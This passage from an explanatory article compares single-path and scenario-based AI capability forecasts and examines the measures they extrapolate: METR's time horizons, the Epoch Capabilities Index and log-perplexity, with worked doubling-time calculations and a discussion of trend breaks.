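# Forecasting AI capability from trends: one expected path or a range of scenarios

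## What a mainline forecast is and what a trend can be evidence for

AI capability forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Much of it relies on extrapolation, in which a forecaster picks a measure, such as a test score or the amount of computing used to build a system, plots its past values against time and extends the curve. Several such measures have risen along fairly regular curves for years, while AI systems have moved from narrow tasks like labelling photographs to working on software for hours unaided. Some forecasters derive one expected course of events from this record, often with years attached, and reason from it, while others think the record leaves several very different futures open.

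The difference affects planning. A person who expects AI to take over AI research next year will drop a five-year project that makes sense to someone who thinks this could happen in 2040.

### One path or several

Hurricane forecasters face a version of this problem. When a hurricane forms in the Atlantic, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes a track, a line of expected positions for the storm's centre over the next five days, and draws a cone around it. *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* explains that the cone encloses a series of circles along the track. The Center sizes each circle so that two-thirds of its forecast errors from the previous five years fall inside. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circles' radius grows from 25 nautical miles at 12 hours to 200 at five days.

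The line on a storm forecast map is a *mainline forecast*, the single course of events that a forecaster treats as expected and reasons from. The cone around it shows how far such forecasts have missed in the past. A *scenario spread* is a set of different futures that a forecaster considers plausible, with or without probabilities attached. For example, the storm might turn out to sea, come ashore, or stall over the coast and flood it. An official can prepare for all of these without deciding which is most likely.

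A mainline forecast can be the most likely path and still probably be wrong. Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, gives an example in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Suppose each month has a 3% chance of some very strange event. In any given month, the most likely outcome is that nothing strange happens, so a forecaster who writes down the most likely outcome month by month predicts no strange events at all. This forecast is the *modal path*, the most probable month-by-month sequence. Over three years, though, the chance of no strange events is only 0.97^36, or about 33%, and the average number of strange events is slightly more than one.

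A *dominant mainline* must meet a stricter standard. It must hold more probability than all its rivals combined, and still do so under other reasonable assumptions. Published forecasts often fall short of this, even when the forecaster is known for bold predictions. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines an early 2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord divides the same distribution by US presidential term and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The next term is the most likely, but nearly two-thirds of the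 probability lies outside it.

The probability of a mainline forecast also depends on how closely the outcome must match it to count as a hit, since no storm follows its forecast track exactly. Lifland similarly argues that vague written forecasts are more likely to come true than detailed ones but less useful to argue with.

### Benchmarks, compute and scaling laws

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that people can compare systems built years apart. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), reports that AI systems did only slightly better than chance on a benchmark of PhD-level science questions in 2023 and had overtaken human experts by 2025. Scores can't exceed 100%, so they must eventually level off even if the systems keep improving. Partly for that reason, many forecasters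 prefer the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The nonprofit METR publishes the best-known series of time horizon estimates.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned, to make the model better at a task such as predicting text. According to Hobbs and colleagues, training compute for the most advanced models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010.

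A quantity that grows fourfold every year grows about a millionfold in ten years. On an ordinary chart, it looks almost flat until the last few years, then rises steeply. A *logarithmic scale* gives equal space to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Growth at a constant percentage rate is a straight line on this scale. If the rate rises, the line bends upward, and if it falls, the line bends downward. Most of the famous charts of AI progress use this scale, and readers can easily forget that one more centimetre of height may represent a tenfold increase.

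A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its computing power. In its simplest form it looks like this:

L = E + A / C^a

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text (its log-perplexity), C is training compute, and E is the error that would remain no matter how much compute was used. A and a are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. The exponent a is small. If it were 0.05, halving the removable part of the error would take about a million times more compute, or ten years of the fourfold growth just mentioned. Researchers value such laws because a formula fitted to models trained with little compute has often predicted the error of models trained with much more.

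The formula doesn't include dates, so a forecast needs a separate estimate of how fast compute will grow. It also doesn't specify what a model can do. A lower error usually goes with a more capable model, but the formula doesn't give the error at which a model can run a research project. Hobbs and colleagues add that scaling laws are regularities in past data, with some theory behind them, and don't guarantee practically useful gains from further scaling.

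### Four claims that people rest on a trend

The most modest claim is that the measure will keep rising. A long record of increases is decent evidence for this, and even people who refuse to name an expected path often accept it. However, Hobbs and colleagues, who used information up to October 2025, counted a halt at roughly that year's level among the plausible futures. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a similar British exercise from June 2026, treats continued improvement as a finding that holds across its scenarios. By then, progress had not halted at the 2025 level, though it could still halt later at a higher one.

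A claim that the measure will rise at a given rate needs more evidence. A New York Times article carried by The Indian Express in April 2026 reported that METR's time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months over the long run, and every three to four months more recently. The Government Office for Science quotes two points from the METR data, about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise, or seven and a half doublings in 23 months, about one every three months. These rates differ because they cover different periods of the same measure.

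Another claim is that the measure will pass a particular score by a particular date. For example, going from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 to one of 160 hours, about a month of human work, takes a little under four doublings. A system would reach 160 hours in April 2028 if each doubling takes seven months, or in March 2027 if each takes three and a half. The claim also assumes that the test can still measure horizons that long. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

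The most ambitious claim is that a series of capability levels, or named stages of ability, will arrive in a given order at given dates. One level, which the AI Futures Project calls Automated Coder, is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places a further level, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. No benchmark defines these levels, so forecasters have to argue that a certain score corresponds to a certain level. The AI Futures Project conceded in August 2026 that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

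So a well-supported trend is much weaker evidence for this last claim than it seems. Even if the curve continues exactly as drawn, the levels could come late because the tests leave out something the job requires, or early by a route the tests don't track.

### Three sources of doubt

Some of the doubt comes from noise in the data. Individual models fall above or below the trend line, tests contain a limited number of tasks, and estimates from a single source can be imprecise. Lifland and colleagues base much of their November 2026 forecast on METR's estimate that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, but METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. More measurements reduce this doubt, which barely weakens the claim that a measure is rising when it has gone up 180-fold.

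Uncertainty about the slope or shape of the curve is harder to reduce. Two curves can fit past data almost equally well and diverge widely a few years later, so this uncertainty grows the further ahead one forecasts. It most weakens claims about when something will happen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that when someone forecasts an exponential, small differences in acceleration become large differences in dates.

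The remaining doubt is about what the score means. METR's time-horizon tasks cover programming and AI research, and their designers need tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, that this selects for tidy problems. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which AI systems handle much shorter tasks than the benchmark trend implies, with the gap widening between June and October. Better error bars on the benchmark would not settle whether he is right about the size of the gap. Ord makes a more general version of the argument in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). Even if METR's trend continues perfectly, he says, nobody knows which task length amounts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what skilled people can.

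*Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* describes a new cone that the National Hurricane Center is trying out in 2026. It uses ellipses instead of circles to separate two kinds of error, because a storm can run ahead of or behind its forecast position, or drift to the left or right of the track. An AI forecaster who publishes a range of dates for a fixed sequence of events has allowed for the events to come early or late, but not for a different sequence. The Center sizes its cone from five years of its own forecast errors. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among AI forecasting's main weaknesses, so the width of any range around an AGI forecast is largely a matter of judgement.

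### Two ways of working from the same evidence

The AI Futures Project extends trends and reasons from the result. Its best-known product is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI systems come to automate AI research. Its August 2026 update describes the method as writing down a concrete trajectory, waiting, checking whether events are roughly following it, and then speeding up or slowing down the rest of the timetable. Much of the appeal of a definite path is that events can prove it wrong. Writing one also shows the writers what they can't make plausible. Lifland told AXRP that they tried for some time to write a happy ending that didn't depend on making AI safe within two or three months, but came up with nothing that seemed realistic. The drawback is that many of the details are individually unlikely, as the group admits. The project's *Clarifying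 how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says its members were never confident of AGI in 2027, and the project's *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last moment in the story "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had become bolder, and all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Zvi, looking at the same new evidence, puts the chance below 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline instead of a possibility. If his assumptions are reasonable, the 2027 forecast is a mainline forecast but not a dominant one.

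Foresight teams in governments and international bodies more often offer several trajectories. Hobbs and colleagues set out four for 2030, from a stall to an acceleration, and assign no probabilities because they judge the evidence insufficient to discount any of them. The experts they consulted mostly expected something in the middle, but all thought a wide range plausible. The Government Office for Science attributes the underlying problem to deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the right model or on the probabilities, and it thinks more data or calculation won't resolve this. Sarma and colleagues compare the approach to that of defence planners, who prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. But a ministry with a fixed budget must still decide how much to spend on each future, and without probabilities it has to improvise the weights. Ord sees a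 worse danger, that officials who hear that several timelines are credible will adopt whichever one suits them, like a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before. He proposes a single, very broad probability distribution instead.

In practice the two approaches overlap. Kokotajlo publishes wide distributions alongside his story, and the OECD team used trend extrapolation to make its scenarios concrete. They differ on whether a reader should reason from one expected path or from a range of scenarios.

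### The order of work

Both kinds of forecaster have much the same jobs to do, and a mistake in an early one carries into the rest. They first choose a measure, and whatever it misses will also be missing from the later steps. They then estimate the slope, with a realistic margin of error, and the shape of the curve, which the past points may not settle. Next they ask what has driven the trend and whether that can continue, and they look at older technologies for a rough idea of how often such trends break. Only then can they translate scores into capability levels and decide whether to state the result as one path, a distribution or a set of scenarios. Once the forecast dates have passed, somebody has to score the forecast and use its errors in making the next one, as the Hurricane Center does each year when it redraws its circles.

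## Choosing the measure of progress to extrapolate

Nobody can measure AI capability directly, so forecasters extrapolate proxies for it. Three of these are METR's time horizon, log-perplexity, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI proposed log-perplexity in November 2026 as a shared measure for AI companies. The research group Epoch AI produces the ECI by combining many benchmarks into one score. All three measures have improved for years, but they are based on different data.

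### Time horizon

METR's main suite in early 2026 had about 230 tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the three sets they came from: research engineering problems in machine learning, a broader collection of software engineering problems, and small operations that take a person seconds or minutes. METR times skilled people doing the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length. Each AI model tries each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

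Models usually pass short tasks and fail long ones. METR assumes that the chance of success falls along a smooth S-shaped curve as tasks get longer:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of completing it. A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β describes how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and it sets the 80% horizon at h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had roughly this ratio in METR's review of its own method a month later, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

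The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take humans. An AI system that succeeds usually finishes much faster, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work alone for 12 hours. It also doesn't mean that a manager can hand over every task shorter than that. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR can't currently measure a 99% horizon. The author estimates that this would take around 300 very varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

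### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because benchmarks saturate so quickly, two models often have no test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI, which stitches such tests together. They give each model a capability C, each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Suppose two benchmarks have slopes of 1, and one model scores 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one. The model is then one unit above the easier benchmark and one unit below the harder one, so the benchmarks are two units apart. An old model that scored 50% on the easier benchmark is therefore two units weaker than a new model that scored 50% on the harder one, even though the two models were never tested on the same benchmark.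 Ho and colleagues applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible pairings.

The formula fixes neither a zero nor a unit, so the researchers set both by giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models have gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's public index uses a different zero and unit, so the 0.55 figure doesn't apply to it. The fit uses no dates, so it doesn't assume the steady rise over time. The result does depend on the choice of benchmarks. For example, splitting one test into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice.

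### Log-perplexity

The third measure is the L of the scaling law. A model reads a text that its developers kept out of its training data, and at each point it assigns probabilities to every possible next piece, or token. If p1, p2 and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

L = −(log p1 + log p2 + … + log pN) / N

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have an L of 0.69, using natural logarithms. OpenAI measures L on its own internal code and reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a recent model. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token has risen from 37% to 47%.

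OpenAI lists four weaknesses of L. Companies train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts, which makes their figures hard to compare. L doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For example, chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, greatly increased what models can do without lowering L.

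The remaining weakness is that nobody knows the floor, the E in the scaling law. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 removed nearly 60% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only a third if it is 0.3.

### Exponential on which scale?

A hypothetical company releases one model a year. The first matches GPT-4 on the Rosetta Stone scale, and each later model scores 0.55 units higher than the one before. Ho and colleagues found that a model's METR time horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is its capability score. The last column below gives the models' scores on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.15 and a slope of 3.

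| Year | Capability score | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 16% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 50% |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 84% |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 96% |

The same four models, taken in the same order, show different growth patterns on different measures. Their capability score rises in a straight line, their time horizon grows exponentially, by a factor of 7.6 every year, and their benchmark score rises by 34 points, then 34, then 12, which looks like slowing progress. The claim that "AI progress is exponential" is therefore incomplete unless the measure is specified.

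The forecast depends on which measure a forecaster extends in a straight line. Between years 2 and 3 the horizon grew by 24 hours. If it grows by another 24, it will be 52 hours in year 4. A forecaster who expects it to multiply by 7.6 again gets 210 hours. Another who extends a straight line through the capability scores also gets 210 hours, because the formula turns equal steps in score into equal multiples of the horizon. These two forecasters may describe progress very differently and still agree on every date. Forecasters usually prefer a scale because past progress looks straight on it. That is a reasonable ground for extrapolation, but it doesn't make that scale the true scale of ability.

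Hours of human labour have the best claim to be a natural unit, since eight hours are twice four. But if they measured ability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at just under five hours, to Opus 4.6, at twelve, would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, which hardly anyone believes. The time people need may rise steeply as problems get harder. A student can need weeks for a proof that a specialist finishes in an afternoon, but few people would call the specialist fifty times as clever.

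The capability score avoids this oddity, but the size of its steps depends on the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. A different curve would widen some gaps and narrow others. The score's zero is also arbitrary, so calling one model twice as capable as another makes no sense. OpenAI expects that as log-perplexity nears its floor, smaller and smaller reductions will bring larger and larger leaps in intelligence. By that account, equal steps in L are not equal steps in ability.

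Some disagreements about the pace of progress shrink when both sides use the same scale. In May 2026, METR's estimate of about 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos caused alarm on social media. Gary Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objected, among other things, that Mythos was not far off trend on the ECI. Adding 0.55 units a year to the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, gives about 3.06 nine months later. The conversion formula puts that at roughly 14 hours, close to METR's estimate.

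### One general ability or many

All of this treats capability as one quantity. The evidence for doing so comes mainly from factor analysis and related methods, which look for hidden variables behind a table of test scores. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on the others, a single number per model can reproduce most of the differences in the table. *One Capability or Many* (2026) found that one component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in the scores of leading models, and that no further factor was distinguishable from what random data would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a similar figure, 75%, using ten benchmarks and 156 models.

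A strong common factor needn't be an ability, though. Among children aged four to sixteen, height, vocabulary and running speed all rise together because they all increase with age. Similarly, large new models beat small old ones at almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests that the leading component in such data is probably largely a proxy for model size. The factor also can't be broader than the tests used to derive it, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* cautions that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.

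Results on individual tasks are mixed. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks of rewriting textbook mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In 30 of the 36 pairs of models, the stronger model solved at least 95% of the tasks the weaker one had solved. This suggests that the tasks have a similar order of difficulty for all the models, but all nine solved 129 of the tasks, which count as agreement in every pair.

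A single score seems much better at separating generations of models than at separating two leaders of similar strength. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) sets about 100 engineering tasks in unfamiliar code. The scores of its two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42 across tasks. They differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, eight in Opus's favour and six in Astra's. Some of that scatter is probably luck, since each model had five runs per task. Ho and colleagues also found that Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images. They cite an analysis by Epoch AI's Greg Burnham that found a second component, which he named "Claudiness", meaning good at coding but poor at vision and mathematics.

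The case for one general ability is also weakest in vision. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use, such as finding and clicking the right button on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. That gap is five to seven doublings, so even if visual skill improves as fast as software skill, with horizons doubling every four to seven months, it would trail by roughly two to four years. A forecaster who uses the software trend to predict when AI will be able to do office work could therefore be wrong by that much, even if the trend itself is accurate.

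The weakness in that 2025 comparison was still present in 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses across 2,876 visual questions that people can answer reliably.

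Kelly and colleagues built their exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd. The results therefore don't measure how often a model fails on everyday questions. They do show that a model can have very high ability in one area and still make mistakes in another that no human expert would make. This is hard to reconcile with reading the common factor as ability at everything.

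Judgement may be another gap. METR's November 2026 update included tasks with no simple right answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Success also varies with the kind of work inside a single company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

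### Do the measures corroborate one another?

Any two quantities that rise over the same years will correlate, so several rising curves shouldn't be counted as independent confirmations. Ho and colleagues report that their capability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, but some correlation is expected because newer models do better on both.

A change in the rate of progress is a better test. Ho and colleagues found that progress on their scale nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. METR's data had suggested an acceleration in the same year, by a factor of about 1.75. Reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems step by step, are an obvious candidate for a common cause, but the break on the capability scale comes some months before they appeared. Ho and colleagues' method also reported an acceleration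 38% of the time, on average, in simulations that had none.

The two measures could also share an artefact. Both use nearly the same S-shaped formula, lean towards mathematics, coding and reasoning, and join easier, older tests to harder, newer ones. If the newer tests separate models more sharply, steady improvement will look like a speed-up when models move from the older tests to the newer ones. Nobody has shown that this explains the apparent speed-up in 2024, but the possibility makes the measures' agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures would be.

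Training also links time horizon and the ECI. The METR author notes that any task a computer can grade can also be used for training, because companies improve models by rewarding them for passing such tasks. Models can then make real gains on many gradable tests at once while improving more slowly at work that can't be graded automatically. In that case, the agreement between time horizon and the ECI would be sound evidence of progress on gradable work but almost no evidence about other work.

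Log-perplexity is more independent of the other measures because it uses no human working times or pass marks, and the drop in L comes from pretraining instead of practice on graded tasks. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures improved much faster in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in computing. So the recent speed-up on other measures is unlikely to be only a result of how people build tests. This evidence is narrow, though, because it comes from one company and one body of code.

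### Measurement error and the shortage of hard tasks

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about eleven times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings. One METR writer says they have no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and sees little sense in caring whether a new model beats the previous best by 10% or 20%.

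Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because METR's suite was running out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, and in early 2026 its longest tasks took people about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the Opus 4.6 estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

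The fitted curve can also give strange results near the edge of the task suite. When METR changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success in Opus 4.6's results, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without those failures, the curve drops more steeply and crosses the 50% success mark at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the same model's horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of a handful of research problems on which it had done very well.

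The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably there partly because someone overestimated their length. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the people who set the times are a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. He concludes that almost nothing of substance can be learned from the graph. That conclusion is too strong for the question of how fast models are improving on this kind of task, but his criticism is a good reason not to treat "12 hours" as a fact about human labour in general.

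Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive to time. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do it. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as Newsroom America reports, along with more open-ended ones.

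Most of these errors affect claims about one model more than claims about the trend. If METR overestimates the length of every task by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the growth rate stays the same. Since the tasks span roughly a 10,000-fold range of lengths, even moderate errors that vary with length barely change the long-run slope. Recent acceleration is harder to measure. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks in the suite had only estimated times. A consistent error in those estimates would distort the newest part of the curve, which is the part forecasters extend.

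## Fitting the trend line and its margin of error

METR's time horizons lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the simplest forecast assumes exponential growth and extends the line. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. Extending the line requires only its current height and its slope. An error in the height shifts the whole line by the same amount, but an error in the slope puts the forecast further off with each year ahead.

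### From scores to a doubling time

To fit the line, a forecaster takes the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon and plots it against the model's release date. With logarithms to base 2, one unit on the vertical axis is one doubling, and the line is

log₂ h = a + b × t

Here h is the horizon, t is the date in years, a sets the line's height and b is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 1/b years. The usual method, least squares, is to choose the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line.

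Two models are enough for a rough check of the doubling time. On METR's revised task suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. That 91-fold rise is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one every 4.9 months. METR's fitted line for the same period gives a doubling every 4.3 months. The line is steeper partly because most of the models came out late in the period, when horizons were rising faster.

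### Start dates

METR (2026) published new doubling times in January, after enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228. These doubling times depend heavily on where the trend line begins.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

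The familiar "seven months" is the 196 days (6.4 months) in the top row, rounded up. The often-quoted "four months" for the period since 2024 comes from the old tasks, and the figure is closer to three on the new tasks. METR didn't rerun the models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so both figures in the top row rely on old estimates for those models.

The table also shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. The new suite cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

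METR's confidence interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days. METR calculates it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, allowing duplicates, and refitting the line each time to see how much the figure changes. The interval therefore reflects chance in which tasks METR included. It doesn't cover the choice of start date, and the long-run figure of 196 days lies well outside it.

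Suppose a forecaster in November 2025 wants to know when the horizon will reach one working month, or 167 hours. METR's estimate for the leading model at the time, Opus 4.5, was 4 hours 49 minutes. The target is 34.7 times as long, so the horizon must double log₂ 34.7 = 5.1 times. At seven months per doubling this takes 36 months, until November 2028. At four months it takes 20 months, until July 2027. Rounding alone changes the first result by three months, since METR's exact long-run figure of 196 days gives 33 months. The newer 89-day figure gives 15 months.

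The starting point is also uncertain. METR's revised estimate for Opus 4.5 has a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of 2.1 doublings. That range equals 15 months of progress at the slow rate and eight at the fast one. In this example, uncertainty about a single model's score adds nearly as much error to the forecast as uncertainty about the slope. It would matter much less for a target twenty doublings away, because the two slopes would give dates 60 months apart.

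Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, faced this choice in a forecast for the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the long-run slope implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by then. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because the trend might have sped up, and gave about 40 hours as the 80th percentile. A four-month doubling time would have implied about 46 hours, so the forecast relied mostly on the slower slope. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative.

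The newest points are unreliable, though, and METR warns that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Readers of *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay from early 2026, pointed out that Opus 4.6 stood out on the chart of 50% horizons but lay roughly on the existing line for 80% horizons. The essay notes that even a temporary speed-up has lasting effects. If horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then return to doubling every seven, they stay about ten times longer than they would have been, a permanent lead of two years.

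Start dates matter for other measures too. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then improved rapidly from GPT-5.3 onwards. A line fitted from GPT-5.3 is therefore much steeper than one fitted to the earlier models. Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Zvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

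### Testing for a break

A steeper recent slope could be luck, because any uneven line has some stretches that are steeper than others, and a forecaster who looks for one will find it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guards against this by testing curves on data that wasn't used to fit them. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve, starting with a single straight line, to the early part of each measure's record and checked how well each predicted the later part. It then added one more observation to the fitting period and repeated the test. Its main criterion was the average error over the following six months. Adding adjustable parts to a curve almost always improves its fit to past data, but it improves predictions only if the extra parts capture something real.

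Epoch ran this test on four measures:

- The **Epoch Capabilities Index**, with data going back to March 2022, sped up.
- **METR's 50% time horizon**, on a logarithmic scale, sped up.
- **A mathematics index**, which Epoch built from several sets of mathematics problems, sped up.
- **WeirdML V2**, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, showed no acceleration. A single straight line predicted it best.

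On the three measures that sped up, two trend lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The result held when Epoch changed which models it counted. One of its checks filled in values for the days between releases, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

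WeirdML V2 is hard to interpret. Epoch suggests that AI companies haven't aimed their recent training at such a restricted setting, which would mean that the acceleration is real but narrow. But the test also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch might have missed a break. The other three measures are good evidence that progress sped up, but only on work that a computer can grade. Epoch also couldn't determine the new rate, because several curves that bend upwards predicted about as well as the two lines.

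Fitting a single line from 2024 treats the one-off jump as part of the trend. If a jump worth one doubling falls in the middle of a two-year window, it raises the fitted slope by about three-quarters of a doubling a year. A forecaster who extends that slope is assuming that similar jumps will keep happening.

There may have been another break since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, based on scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate. If time horizons still track the index, a doubling time of four months would shrink to about two. Outsiders can't fully check the assessment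 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Progress as a random walk

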